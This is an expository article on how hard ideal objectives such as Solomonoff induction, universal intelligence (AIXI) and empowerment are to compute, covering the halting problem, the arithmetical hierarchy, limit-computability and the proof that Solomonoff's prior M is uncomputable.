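# Uncomputable, limit-computable, intractable and inapproximable: how hard ideal objectives are to compute

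## Three ideal objectives and what it takes to compute them

An ideal objective is a formula for what a perfect learner or agent would compute, however long the computation takes. Researchers use such formulas as a standard for practical systems and a starting point for approximations. Ray Solomonoff's universal induction, from 1964, predicts how a data sequence will continue by weighing every program that could have produced it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence scores an agent by the rewards it collects across all computable environments. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses.

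None of these definitions includes time or memory, but a designer who wants to use one still has to compute something. Some of these quantities are impossible for any program to compute, and others would take longer to compute than anyone can wait.

### Algorithms, Turing machines and shortest programs

An algorithm is a procedure of fixed rules that needs no judgement to follow. Proving that no algorithm does a certain job requires an exact definition of an algorithm, and Alan Turing supplied the standard one in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the symbol under the head and the machine's internal state determine which rule applies, and that rule specifies what the head writes, where it moves and which state comes next. The machine may eventually halt or may run forever.

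*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) likens a Turing machine to an ordinary computer whose memory can always be extended. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything a person could calculate by a fixed procedure. The thesis is not a theorem, because "fixed procedure" is an informal idea, but every serious attempt to define it precisely has led to the same class of computations. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can simulate any other Turing machine when given a description of it, much as a laptop can run different programs.

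Statements about difficulty rest on two conventions. Input size is the length of the description that the algorithm receives, so the number one million, written in decimal, has size seven. Theorists usually judge an algorithm by its worst case, which is the input of a given size on which it takes longest. A problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy on most inputs that arise in practice.

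A proof that something is uncomputable has a similar limit, because it rules out only a single method that works for every input. For any one input with a finite answer, some program prints that answer, even if nobody can tell which program it is. For example, if AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined, has one fixed lifetime, its best policy is a finite list of instructions and therefore trivially computable. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) therefore asked for an algorithm that takes the lifetime as input and works for every lifetime.

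Universal machines also give a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program p that makes a fixed universal machine U output x:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\mathrm{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

One thousand nines in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. For a typical random thousand-digit number, nothing much shorter will do than a program that contains the whole number. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant, since one can put the same simulator in front of every program. (The constant can be awkward. For any monstrously complex string, someone could build a machine on which its complexity is 1.)

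No algorithm computes K. One can only approximate it from above (Hutter, 2007, *Algorithmic Information Theory*). A search may keep finding shorter programs for x, but the search doesn't establish that the latest one is the shortest.

### The three formulas

Solomonoff's universal prior, M, turns the preference for short programs into probabilities. The formula is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

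Each minimal program whose output begins with x contributes 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and M(x) is the total. A program is minimal if no shorter beginning of it already yields x. Without this restriction, useless bits on the end would make one program count many times. Hutter gives an equivalent interpretation in which M(x) is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with x when each bit of its program is chosen by a fair coin toss.

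Suppose that on some toy machine just three programs print something beginning with 0101, one of 3 bits and two of 5 bits. Then M(0101) is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32, or 3/16. Suppose also that the 3-bit program and one of the 5-bit programs print 0 next, while the other prints 1. Then M(01010) is 1/8 + 1/32, or 5/32. The predicted probability that the next digit is 0 is 5/32 divided by 3/16, or 5/6. On a universal machine, infinitely many programs contribute to M. If an algorithm can generate the sequence, the probability that M gives to the correct next digit converges rapidly to 1.

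Universal intelligence applies the same weighting to environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, model an agent π as a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a computable rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

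Here E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. The formula multiplies V for each environment by a weight, 2 to the power of minus the environment's complexity, and adds up the results. An environment of complexity 10 has a weight of about one thousandth, and one of complexity 20 about one millionth.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores low on this scale. Chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of its observations, actions and the rewards that followed, and mostly repeats the actions that have brought the most reward. They argue for this ranking from the formula without calculating the scores, because nobody has the values of K needed to do so. AIXI is the agent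 with the highest possible Υ.

Empowerment leaves out reward altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the most information that an agent could send from its actuators to its own sensors by way of the environment. With A for the agent's action and S for its later sensor reading, the formula is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S), \qquad I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

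H(S) is the uncertainty about the sensor reading, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the action. Their difference, the mutual information, measures how much the action reveals about the reading. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over all probability distributions p(a) on the available actions. It is the capacity of the communication channel from actions to sensors.

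Suppose an agent in a hallway has four actions. Going north leads to the kitchen, going east leads to the study, and going south or west leads to the cellar. The action determines the room, so H(S | A) is zero, and the task is to make the room as uncertain as possible before the action is chosen. Choosing the four actions with equal probability gives the cellar probability 1/2 and the other rooms 1/4 each, for an entropy of 1.5 bits. Giving north and east probability 1/3 each and splitting the last 1/3 between south and west makes the three rooms equally likely, which raises the entropy to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

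Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive the general rule in *Empowerment* that, in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states the agent can reach. For example, if the agent's sensors cannot tell the kitchen from the study, only two distinguishable outcomes remain and the empowerment of the hallway drops to 1 bit. If the agent moves to a random room with the same odds whichever action it takes, empowerment is zero.

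The definition extends to sequences of actions. In a maze that Salge and colleagues describe, the agent has five actions, so there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 95 trillion sequences of twenty. Trying every sequence is therefore slow, but proving that every other method is slow too takes a different kind of argument from counting sequences.

Part of the current interest in empowerment comes from AI safety. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) want to use measures of power to recognise an AI system that is accumulating it and to track how much people retain. They also show that, because empowerment is measured without reference to goals, an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment may prefer to give that person broad influence over things irrelevant to any goal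 the person might have.

### Computing a real number

The hallway's empowerment, log₂ 3, is computable even though its digits, which begin 1.58496, go on forever without repeating and no computer can print them all. A real number is computable if some program accepts any requested precision, say one part in a million, and after finitely many steps returns a fraction guaranteed to be that close. Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2022), in *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions*, give the example of a channel that flips each bit with a fixed fractional probability, such as one in ten. Its capacity is not the solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, yet standard algorithms can compute it to any precision.

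Computing a number requires a guarantee on how far each estimate is from the true value, a requirement that Boche, Pohl and Poor (2025) trace back to Turing in *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees*. Estimates can converge to the right number without such a guarantee. This happens with K, where each shorter program lowers the estimate but there is no computable bound on how much further it has to fall.

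### Valuing, scoring and maximizing

"Computing an objective" can mean any of three tasks, which a game from Legg and Hutter helps to separate. Each round, someone tosses two fair 50-cent coins and the player guesses the number of heads. A correct guess wins both coins. Valuing means finding the best achievable average, which is 50 cents a round. Scoring means finding the average that a given agent earns, such as 25 cents for a player who always guesses zero heads. Maximizing means finding the guess that earns the most, which is one head.

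For universal intelligence, scoring means computing Υ for a given agent, and maximizing means acting as AIXI would. For empowerment, valuing means computing a state's empowerment in bits. Scoring would mean rating a way of behaving by the empowerment of the states it visits, and maximizing would mean finding the action that leads to the most empowered state. Universal induction involves only valuing, unless someone uses its predictions to choose actions.

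Knowing the best option usually makes it possible to compute the best value, but the best value can be computable even when the best option is not. Boche and colleagues recount that one algorithm can find the minimum value of any computable continuous function on a box-shaped region to any precision. The point where the minimum occurs is also computable if it is unique, but if there are several such points, some or even all of them may be uncomputable. Huffmann and Boche (2025), in *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions*, credit this result to Ernst Specker and prove a similar one for a standard problem in data compression.

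Ties are one source of the trouble. Suppose two actions have exactly equal value and a program computes both values to ever more digits. The program can never rule out a difference in later digits, so if it waits for a proof that one action is at least as good as the other, it may wait forever, even though either would be fine. It can avoid this by accepting a small loss ε. It then computes both values to within ε/2, takes the action with the larger estimate, and loses at most ε. Researchers call such a choice ε-optimal.

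Whether an algorithm can approximately maximize channel capacity's objective, mutual information, and with it empowerment's, depends on what "approximately" refers to. Boche, Schaefer and Poor prove that no algorithm can take an arbitrary channel and return a distribution over inputs that achieves its capacity, or even one within a given tolerated distance of such a distribution. Yet capacity itself is computable, so a program can search through distributions until it finds one whose mutual information is within ε of the maximum, though that distribution may not be close to one that achieves capacity.

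We can also conclude less about empowered agents from this negative result than it might seem, because the maximizing distribution is used only to assign a number to a state. Both Salge and colleagues and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state explicitly that the agent does not carry out this distribution as a plan.

### Four grades of difficulty

Legg and Hutter argue that an ideal nobody can compute can still be useful as a definition, because a definition and a practical test are different things. For example, nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but the mathematical definition of randomness is better for requiring that there be none, since a patterned sequence could pass any fixed list of tests. Leike and Hutter are stricter, and hold that an ideal agent must at least be limit-computable to be of any use as a guide to practical research. Legg and Hutter's view seems sufficient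 for reasoning about what intelligence is, but an engineer who hopes that more computing power will bring a system closer to the ideal has reason to side with Leike and Hutter.

An objective is *uncomputable* if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input or, for a real number, gives it to any requested precision. It is *limit-computable*, the mildest way of being uncomputable, if some algorithm produces estimates that converge to the right answer but need not indicate when they have settled. A problem is *intractable* if algorithms can solve it, but none can do so in time that grows only polynomially with input size (like n² rather than 2ⁿ). Proofs of intractability usually rely on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly. A problem is *inapproximable* if no algorithm, or in some cases no fast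 algorithm, can guarantee an answer within a stated factor or margin of the best.

A program could find a perfect chess move by following every possible line of play to its end. This method is certain to work, but it is so slow that no computer will ever finish it. The halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually finish, has no general method at all. If a program has been running for an hour, we can keep waiting, and we will have the answer if it finishes. Until then, we can't tell from the wait whether the program is slow or will run forever. Turing's 1936 work implies that no method can decide this for every program, even on a faster computer.

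## 1936 to 1965: the halting problem and computation in the limit

The halting problem grew out of a question about logic. David Hilbert had asked for a fixed procedure to determine whether any given formula of logic is provable, a task called the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"). Turing (1936) proved in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* that no such procedure exists. As part of the proof, he showed that no machine can decide certain questions about machines.

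Turing's machines print the binary digits of a real number, so a machine that works properly goes on printing forever. He called a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many digits and "circular" if it prints only finitely many, whether it stops or keeps moving without printing. He showed that no machine can sort all machines into these two groups. Textbooks usually prove the corresponding result about halting instead, because the argument is shorter.

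### A program that runs on its own text

A program is text, so a program can take another program's text, or its own, as input, much as a word counter can count the words in its own source code. The standard proof uses this fact in four steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) gives the proof in the notation of computable functions.

1. Suppose that some program H solves the halting problem. Given any program p and any input n, H finishes after a finite time and prints "halts" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
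2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to find out what p does when p's input is its own text. If H prints "runs forever", D stops. If H prints "halts", D enters an endless loop.
3. D is an ordinary program with a text of its own. Run D on that text.
4. If D stops, H must have printed "runs forever" about this very run, and H was wrong. If D runs forever, H must have printed "halts", and H was wrong again.

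This contradicts the assumption in step 1 that H is always right, so no such program exists. The argument does not depend on H's method, speed or memory. For any proposed halting tester, the recipe in step 2 produces a particular program on which the tester either answers wrongly or never answers.

Turing knew a short proof like this but worried that it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". He therefore gave a longer one that shows how the machine gets stuck. He assumed that a tester for circle-free machines exists and built a new machine around it. The new machine goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, each of which may encode a machine. When the tester finds the nth circle-free machine, the new machine computes and prints the nth digit of that machine's output.

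Eventually the machine reaches the number that encodes it. The verdict can't be "circular", because each stage of the work ends in finite time and there are infinitely many circle-free machines to find, so the printing never stops. If the verdict is "circle-free", and this is, say, the thousandth such machine, it has to compute its own thousandth digit. To do that, it simulates itself up to the thousandth digit, where the instruction is again to simulate itself up to the thousandth digit. It never finds the digit and prints nothing further, so it is circular, which contradicts the verdict.

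### Passing the difficulty on

Once one problem is proved undecidable, reductions can extend the result to others. For example, no algorithm can decide whether a given program ever prints the symbol 0. We can convert any program p into a program p′ that does the same work but prints a new symbol wherever p would print 0, and then prints 0 if it reaches the point where p would halt. So p′ prints 0 exactly if p halts. If an algorithm could decide whether a program ever prints 0, we could apply it to p′ to decide whether p halts, which no algorithm can do.

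To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one. The direction is easy to get backwards. A translation from printing into halting would show only that printing is no harder than halting.

Turing proved the same result about printing 0, but he had to start from the circle-free problem, and his reduction is stranger. He supposed that a tester could determine whether any given machine ever prints 0. He then considered a series of variants of a machine, where the first variant replaces the machine's first 0 with another symbol, the second replaces its first two 0s, and so on. A new machine applies the tester to each variant in turn and prints 0 if it finds one that never prints 0. Turing applied the tester to this new machine to determine whether the original prints 0 infinitely often. The same method works for the digit 1, and the two results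 together determine whether the original machine is circle-free. The reduction uses the tester both inside the new machine and on it, and it became clear why one use would not have been enough only with the ranking of uncomputable problems described below.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no algorithm can decide whether a program correctly adds any two numbers. Given any program p, we can write a program that first runs p and, if p halts, adds the two numbers it received. This program adds correctly exactly if p halts, so an algorithm that recognized correct addition would also solve the halting problem. People can still prove that a particular program adds correctly.

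### Confirming without refuting

Running a program can confirm that it halts, but never that it runs forever. The proofs so far don't make this distinction and treat "uncomputable" as one condition. Consider a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. It halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true, the search never ends, and only a mathematical proof could show this.

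No procedure confirms every case of non-halting, though some detect many endless loops, for example by looking for repeating patterns. This follows from Emil Post's 1944 theorem that a question is computable if one procedure confirms every "yes" and another confirms every "no". One can run both procedures side by side, a step of each at a time, and one of them must finish and give the answer. The halting problem has a procedure for "yes" but is uncomputable, so it cannot have a procedure for "no".

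A method can solve the halting problem if it may change its answer. It starts with the guess "never halts" and runs the program, then changes the guess to "halts" if the program stops. For every program, the guess is eventually right and changes at most once, so halting is limit-computable. However, the method gives no sign that a guess of "never halts" is final.

### Estimates from one side

The same asymmetry appears with numbers. A real number is *lower semicomputable* if some program produces a sequence of fractions that converges to it and never decreases, and *upper semicomputable* if the sequence instead never increases. We can approximate Kolmogorov complexity only from above, so it is upper semicomputable.

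A number with both properties is computable. Let the lower estimates be l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ … and the upper estimates u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ …, all converging to x. For every k,

$$l_k \le x \le u_k .$$

To compute x to within a tolerance ε, we run both programs until the upper and lower estimates differ by less than ε. This takes finitely many steps because both estimates approach x, and either estimate is then within ε of x. Archimedes estimated π this way, using the perimeters of polygons inside a circle of diameter 1 as lower estimates and the perimeters of polygons around it as upper estimates. With 96-sided polygons, he showed that π is between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7, so either bound is within about 0.002 of π.

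The halting probability is a number for which the outer polygons are missing. Choose a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time, and supply the bits by tossing a fair coin. The halting probability Ω, which Gregory Chaitin defined in 1975, is the probability that the machine eventually halts:

$$\Omega = \sum_{p\ \text{halts}} 2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

The sum defining Ω includes only programs that the machine reads to the end before halting, so none of them is the beginning of another. We can estimate Ω from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever a program of length ℓ halts. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the same procedure for the universal prior M, which is also lower semicomputable.

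A toy machine with four programs shows the problem. Program 0 halts after five steps, program 10 after a thousand, program 111 after a billion, and program 110 never. The estimate rises to 1/2, then to 3/4, and after a billion steps to 7/8, the true value. At step 2,000 the estimate is 3/4 and two programs are still running. Each would add 1/8 if it halted, so the final value could be 3/4, 7/8 or 1, and an observer can't tell which from the run so far.

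If that person knew that Ω is 7/8, they could work out whether program 110 halts. They would wait until the estimate reached 7/8 and conclude that 110 never halts, because its halting would raise the total to 1. In the same way, the first n binary digits of Ω for a universal machine would be enough to work out which programs of up to n bits halt. An algorithm that computed Ω to any requested precision would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. It follows that the rising estimates have no computable error bound that shrinks to zero.

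Limit-computable numbers are a wider class, because their estimates may go down as well as up. One example is the difference between the halting probabilities of two machines of this kind. The estimate rises whenever a program halts on the first machine and falls whenever a program halts on the second. It still converges, but at any given moment it may be too high or too low, whereas an estimate that only rises is always a lower bound on the true value.

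### Ranking the uncomputable

Stephen Kleene in 1943 and Andrzej Mostowski in 1947 independently developed the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks uncomputable problems by the form of the question (Ambos-Spies and Fejer, 2006, *Degrees of Unsolvability*). To place a problem in the hierarchy, one writes the question as a string of "there exists" and "for all" phrases in front of a statement that a program can check, such as "p halts on input n within t steps". The level is the number of alternating blocks of these phrases. Σ marks questions that begin with "there exists", and Π marks those that begin with "for all".

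| Class | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | There is a t such that p halts within t steps | Does p halt? |
| Π₁ | For all t, p is still running after t steps | Does p run forever? |
| Σ₂ | There is an m such that, for all n > m and all t, p is still running on input n after t steps | Does p halt on only finitely many inputs? |
| Π₂ | For all n there is a t such that p halts on input n within t steps | Does p halt on every input? |

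A program can confirm a "yes" to a Σ₁ question by searching for a suitable t. A direct search can't confirm either answer to the Π₂ question of whether p halts on every input. Confirming a "yes" would require solving a halting problem for each of infinitely many inputs, and confirming a "no" would require establishing that p runs forever on some input. Kleene proved that every level of the hierarchy contains problems that belong to no lower level.

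Turing's circle-free problem belongs to Π₂, because a machine is circle-free if, for every k, there is a time by which it has printed k digits. It is also at least as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input. Given a program p, we can build a machine that runs p on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn and prints a digit each time p halts. That machine prints forever exactly if p halts on every input. Whether a machine ever prints 0 is only a Σ₁ question, and no single translation turns every Π₂ question into a Σ₁ one, so Turing had to use his tester a second time.

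We can also compare uncomputable problems by asking which others we could solve if we had the solution to one. In 1939 Turing described machines with an "oracle", an imaginary device that correctly answers any question of one fixed type in a single step. He used the idea briefly and for a different purpose. According to Ambos-Spies and Fejer, Post took it up in 1944 as a general way to rank unsolvable problems by which oracles would solve them. An oracle for halting settles every Σ₁ and Π₁ question. It doesn't settle whether a program halts on every input, or whether a program with access to the oracle will itself halt. The proof with H and D works unchanged for programs that can consult the oracle.

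### The limit lemma

The limit-computable problems, which a program can solve with guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, are exactly the problems that a program with a halting oracle can solve. This result is called the limit lemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to Shoenfield's *On Degrees of Unsolvability* (1959).

Suppose first that a program produces guesses that eventually settle. After each guess, a second program can ask the oracle whether a search for a later, different guess would ever halt. If the answer is yes, the second program moves on to the next guess. Because the guesses settle, the answer is eventually no, and the current guess is then final.

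If a program solves the problem with a halting oracle, the oracle can be replaced by guessing "never halts" and revising. At stage s, the main program runs for s steps. Each time it queries the oracle about another program, that program also runs for s steps, and the answer is "halts" if it finishes and "never halts" otherwise. Some answers will be wrong at early stages, so the result may be wrong too. But when the main program receives correct answers, it makes only finitely many queries before it finishes. Once s is large enough for the main program to finish and for every halting program among those queried to halt, all the answers are right, and the result is right at every stage from then on.

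In the hierarchy, the limit-computable problems are those that are both Σ₂ and Π₂, a class that logicians call Δ₂. The answer is "yes" if there exists a stage such that, for all later stages, the guess is "yes", which is a Σ₂ condition. The "no" answers have a description of the same form, which makes the problem Π₂ as well. Similarly, one level down, Post's theorem shows that a problem is computable if it is both Σ₁ and Π₁.

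### Gold and Putnam, 1965

The March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* carried two consecutive papers on guessing. In *Limiting Recursion*, Gold (1965) considered procedures that produce guesses forever. Such a procedure solves a class of problems "in the limit" if, for each problem in the class, all guesses after some finite point are correct and the same. Gold was already thinking about learning, having written a report for the RAND Corporation the year before on identifying languages in the limit.

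Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, relaxed the ordinary idea of a decision procedure in two ways. The procedure may "change its mind" any finite number of times, and nobody has to be able to tell when it has finished. He compared such procedures to empirical inquiry. If we always accept the latest answer, we make finitely many mistakes and eventually have the right answer, though we are never sure that we have it. Putnam proved that the questions these procedures can answer are exactly those that are both Σ₂ and Π₂, which agrees with the limit lemma. Putnam (1961) had already issued a version of the paper as a New York University report.

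He also studied problems where one fixed limit on the number of changes holds for every input. These are the problems we can build from Σ₁ questions with "and", "or" and "not". An example is whether program A halts while program B runs forever. The first guess is "no". It changes to "yes" if A halts while B is still running, and back to "no" if B halts later, so two changes are always enough.

A limit on the number of changes gives a partial stopping rule, because an answer is final once the procedure has used all its changes. If A and B have both halted, the answer is final. If A has halted but B is still running, the answer may change once more or may never change again. Limiting the number of changes does not limit how long the next one may take.

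### Why there is no general stopping rule

Suppose there were a computable function b such that, for every input x, the guesses about x have settled by stage b(x). Then an ordinary algorithm could solve the problem by computing b(x), running the guessing procedure up to that stage and printing the current guess. So no computable bound exists for an uncomputable problem. The same argument works for real numbers, with b giving a stage by which the estimates are within ε of the true value.

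It also covers rules that decide when to stop based on the run so far, instead of fixing a stage in advance. For example, a rule might stop once an estimate has stayed the same for ten times as long as it took to reach it. If a computable rule of this kind always stopped at a right answer, following it would compute the quantity. So for an uncomputable quantity, every such rule either stops at a wrong answer or never stops on some input.

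The "busy beaver" problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how large the missing bound for the halting problem would have to be. One version is to find the longest run that eventually halts among two-symbol Turing machines with a given number of states, started on a blank tape. The longest such runs for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. For five states the longest is 47,176,870 steps, as an online collaboration proved in 2024. A five-state machine still running after that many steps will therefore never halt. So a stopping rule can exist for a restricted class of programs, but people had to prove this one by working out how the machines in that class behave. No computable function gives a valid bound for every number of states, because such a function would solve the halting problem.

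### Acting on a provisional answer

For a limit-computable objective, we can still use an anytime algorithm, which Leike and Hutter describe as a program that one can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the correct one if the program has run long enough, but we do not know how long that is. More computing time brings the answer closer in the long run, but an estimate that can move both up and down may temporarily get worse.

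Computing an answer in the limit is more useful when a wrong provisional answer does little harm. Suppose we are looking for the shortest program that prints a data file, and we stop the search after a day. The shortest program found by then still prints the file correctly, though it may take up more storage space than necessary. Now suppose we want to know whether a control program will ever open a certain valve, so we run it and guess "never" until it does. The guess is right in the limit, as it was for halting, but we can correct a wrong "never" only once the valve opens, which may be too late. Here it would be better to restrict the problem to control programs simple enough for someone to prove that the valve stays shut.

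The direction of the estimates also matters. If a quantity is lower semicomputable, it can be approximated from below by estimates that never decrease. An estimate of 3/4 is then enough for a decision that requires only that the quantity exceed 0.7, however long the rest of the computation would take. The same estimate can't justify a decision that requires the quantity to stay below 0.8, because later estimates may be higher. If estimates can move both ways, the current one doesn't guarantee that either condition holds.

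Above the limit-computable level, no procedure can make guesses that always settle on the right answer, even if it runs forever, which is why Leike and Hutter draw their line for ideal agents there. One problem above that level is deciding whether a program halts on every input. Suppose some procedure's guesses settled on the right answer for every program. Build a program q that, on input n, goes through the procedure's guesses about q itself, starting from the nth, and halts at the first "no". (A theorem that Kleene published in 1938 lets a program use its own text in this way.) If the guesses about q settle on "no", q eventually reaches a "no" from every starting point, so it halts on every input and the right answer is "yes". If they settle on "yes", then for every large enough n the guesses from the nth onward are all "yes", so q runs forever on those inputs and the right answer is "no".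 The guesses about q therefore can't settle on the right answer, so no such procedure exists.

Describing the answer as a limit is still possible, but it takes one limit inside another. For a fixed n, a procedure guesses whether p halts on all inputs up to n, and its guesses eventually settle. The outer limit is taken over these settled answers as n increases. If p halts on every input, they are all "yes", and otherwise they are "no" from some n onwards. *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur, 1975) proved that repeating Gold's limit operation in this way characterizes every level of the hierarchy above the first. An ordinary computation cannot carry out the nested version, because it would have to detect that the guesses for one n had settled before moving on to the next. A designer can make the problem easier by asking only whether p halts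 on every input up to one million. This is a Σ₁ question, and if the answer is yes, running p on those inputs will eventually confirm it.

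## 1964 to 2015: the grade of universal induction

Universal induction depends on what every possible program prints, including programs that run forever, which makes it hard to compute. Its inventor, Solomonoff, offered four models of prediction in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), but few rigorous results about them. One model weighs a sequence by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. Another averages over all computable probability distributions, and Solomonoff noted in the same paper that this average is uncomputable (Sterkenburg, *Solomonoff Induction*, 2026). In their obituary of him, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Péter Gács and Paul Vitányi find only veiled suggestions in his early papers that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and that programs can approximate it.

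Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, made M mathematically rigorous around 1970. In 2015, Leike and Hutter determined exactly how uncomputable M and its variants are. But the basic reason no predictor of this kind can be computable had already been published a year before Solomonoff's paper.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Putnam attacked the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam proved that no predictor can meet two demands, which Sterkenburg reconstructs in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. The first is that whenever the data follow a pattern that some program generates, the predictor eventually gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half and keeps doing so. The second is that the predictor is computable.

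A program can use any computable predictor of binary sequences to build a sequence one bit at a time, assuming for simplicity that the predictor's probabilities are fractions. At each step, the program computes the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far. It writes 1 if this probability is below one half and 0 otherwise. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half.

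The resulting sequence can be very simple. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the next bit after k ones in n bits is 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). The rule starts at 1/2, so we write 0. It then gives 1/3, so we write 1, then 2/4, so we write 0, then 2/5, so we write 1. The sequence is 010101…, and a predictor that only counts frequencies will never learn this pattern. Another computable predictor could easily learn it, but that predictor would have its own diagonal sequence.

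Carnap responded that he wanted to consider only laws in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. He thought no physicist would take seriously Putnam's example of a law that singles out the prime-numbered positions. When Putnam introduced the example, he had argued that scientists could discover such a law if it were true, and that an adequate reconstruction of their methods must therefore allow for its discovery.

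Putnam also believed that ordinary scientific practice escapes the argument. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each moment they can use the earliest proposal that fits all the data. This method will settle on any true computable hypothesis, provided somebody proposes it. But no program can list all the computable hypotheses without also listing some that fail to give a prediction, so a complete stream of proposals is uncomputable. Sterkenburg, building on earlier work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, concludes that Putnam's favoured method is in the same position as Carnap's, because it either uses a computable stream that misses some hypotheses or depends on an uncomputable source.

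### M from below

M satisfies Putnam's first demand but not the second. Like the halting probability, it is lower semicomputable because we can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight once its output begins with x.

The proof that M is not computable is Putnam's argument again. The version here follows Leike and Hutter, with an added margin for rounding. If a program could compute M to any requested precision, it could also compute M's predictions, which are ratios of its values. We could then build a sequence z by estimating the probabilities of 0 and 1 to within 0.05 at each step and writing the bit with the lower estimate. The two true probabilities add up to at most 1, so the bit we write has a probability of at most 0.55. For the first t bits of z this gives

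$$M(z_{1:t}) \le 0.55^{\,t}.$$

But some program prints z. If that program is L bits long, it contributes at least 2^(−L) to M(z₁…zₜ) for every t, so M(z₁…zₜ) cannot also shrink towards zero. If L is 1,000, the contradiction occurs at the 1,160th bit.

M still has a diagonal sequence, on which it never does better than guessing. No program can print this sequence, because it would have to compute M's predictions, which are uncomputable. M's guarantee covers only sequences from computable sources, so failing on this one doesn't violate it.

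Levin's construction achieves this by admitting programs that may stop printing. No program can list exactly those programs that print forever, but listing all programs is easy. The corresponding class consists of the probability assignments that a program can approximate from below. M belongs to this class and *dominates* it, meaning that for every other member ν there is a positive constant c such that M(x) is at least c times ν(x) for every x. No computable distribution dominates all the other computable distributions.

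### Why a prediction is harder than the prior

A predictor needs the probability of the next bit given the data, and this is a ratio:

$$M(1 \mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}.$$

We can approximate both numbers from below. Their ratio may nonetheless move either way, because a rise in the denominator pulls it down.

The toy machine from the beginning has three programs whose output starts with 0101. The 3-bit program and one of the 5-bit programs print 0 next, and the other 5-bit program prints 1. Suppose the 3-bit program prints these bits first. The estimated probability of a 0 is then 1, since no other program has contributed to the estimate yet, and an observer who stopped here would be wrongly certain of the next bit. The estimate drops to 4/5 when the program that continues with 1 has printed its bits too. The last program then raises it to 5/6, the correct value.

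M(x) is never zero, so the ratio converges and the predictions are limit-computable. One might hope for some cleverer procedure whose estimates of the prediction only rise. Leike and Hutter proved that none exists, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof:

1. Suppose that a program can approximate M's predictions from below. M learns the sequence 111…, so after enough 1s it must give another 1 a probability above one half. The rising estimates will eventually confirm this for some number of 1s.
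2. Search all the possible numbers in parallel until the estimates confirm one. Write that many 1s, followed by a 0.
3. Repeat the search from there. A sequence that continues with 1s forever is still computable, so M must again come to expect a 1. Write as many 1s as it takes, then another 0, and so on.

The sequence is computable, but M infinitely often assigns a probability above one half to a 1 when the next bit is 0, so M's predictions never converge to the right ones. This contradicts M's guarantee, so the program in step 1 cannot exist.

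### Programs that fall silent

If the toy machine is given a fourth program, 4 bits long, which prints 0101 and then nothing more, M(0101) rises from 3/16 to 1/4, while the values for 01010 and 01011 stay at 5/32 and 1/32. The predicted probability of a 0 is now 5/8 and that of a 1 is 1/8. These add up to 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 is the probability that no further bit arrives. M is therefore a *semimeasure*, a probability assignment whose probabilities for the next bit may sum to less than 1.

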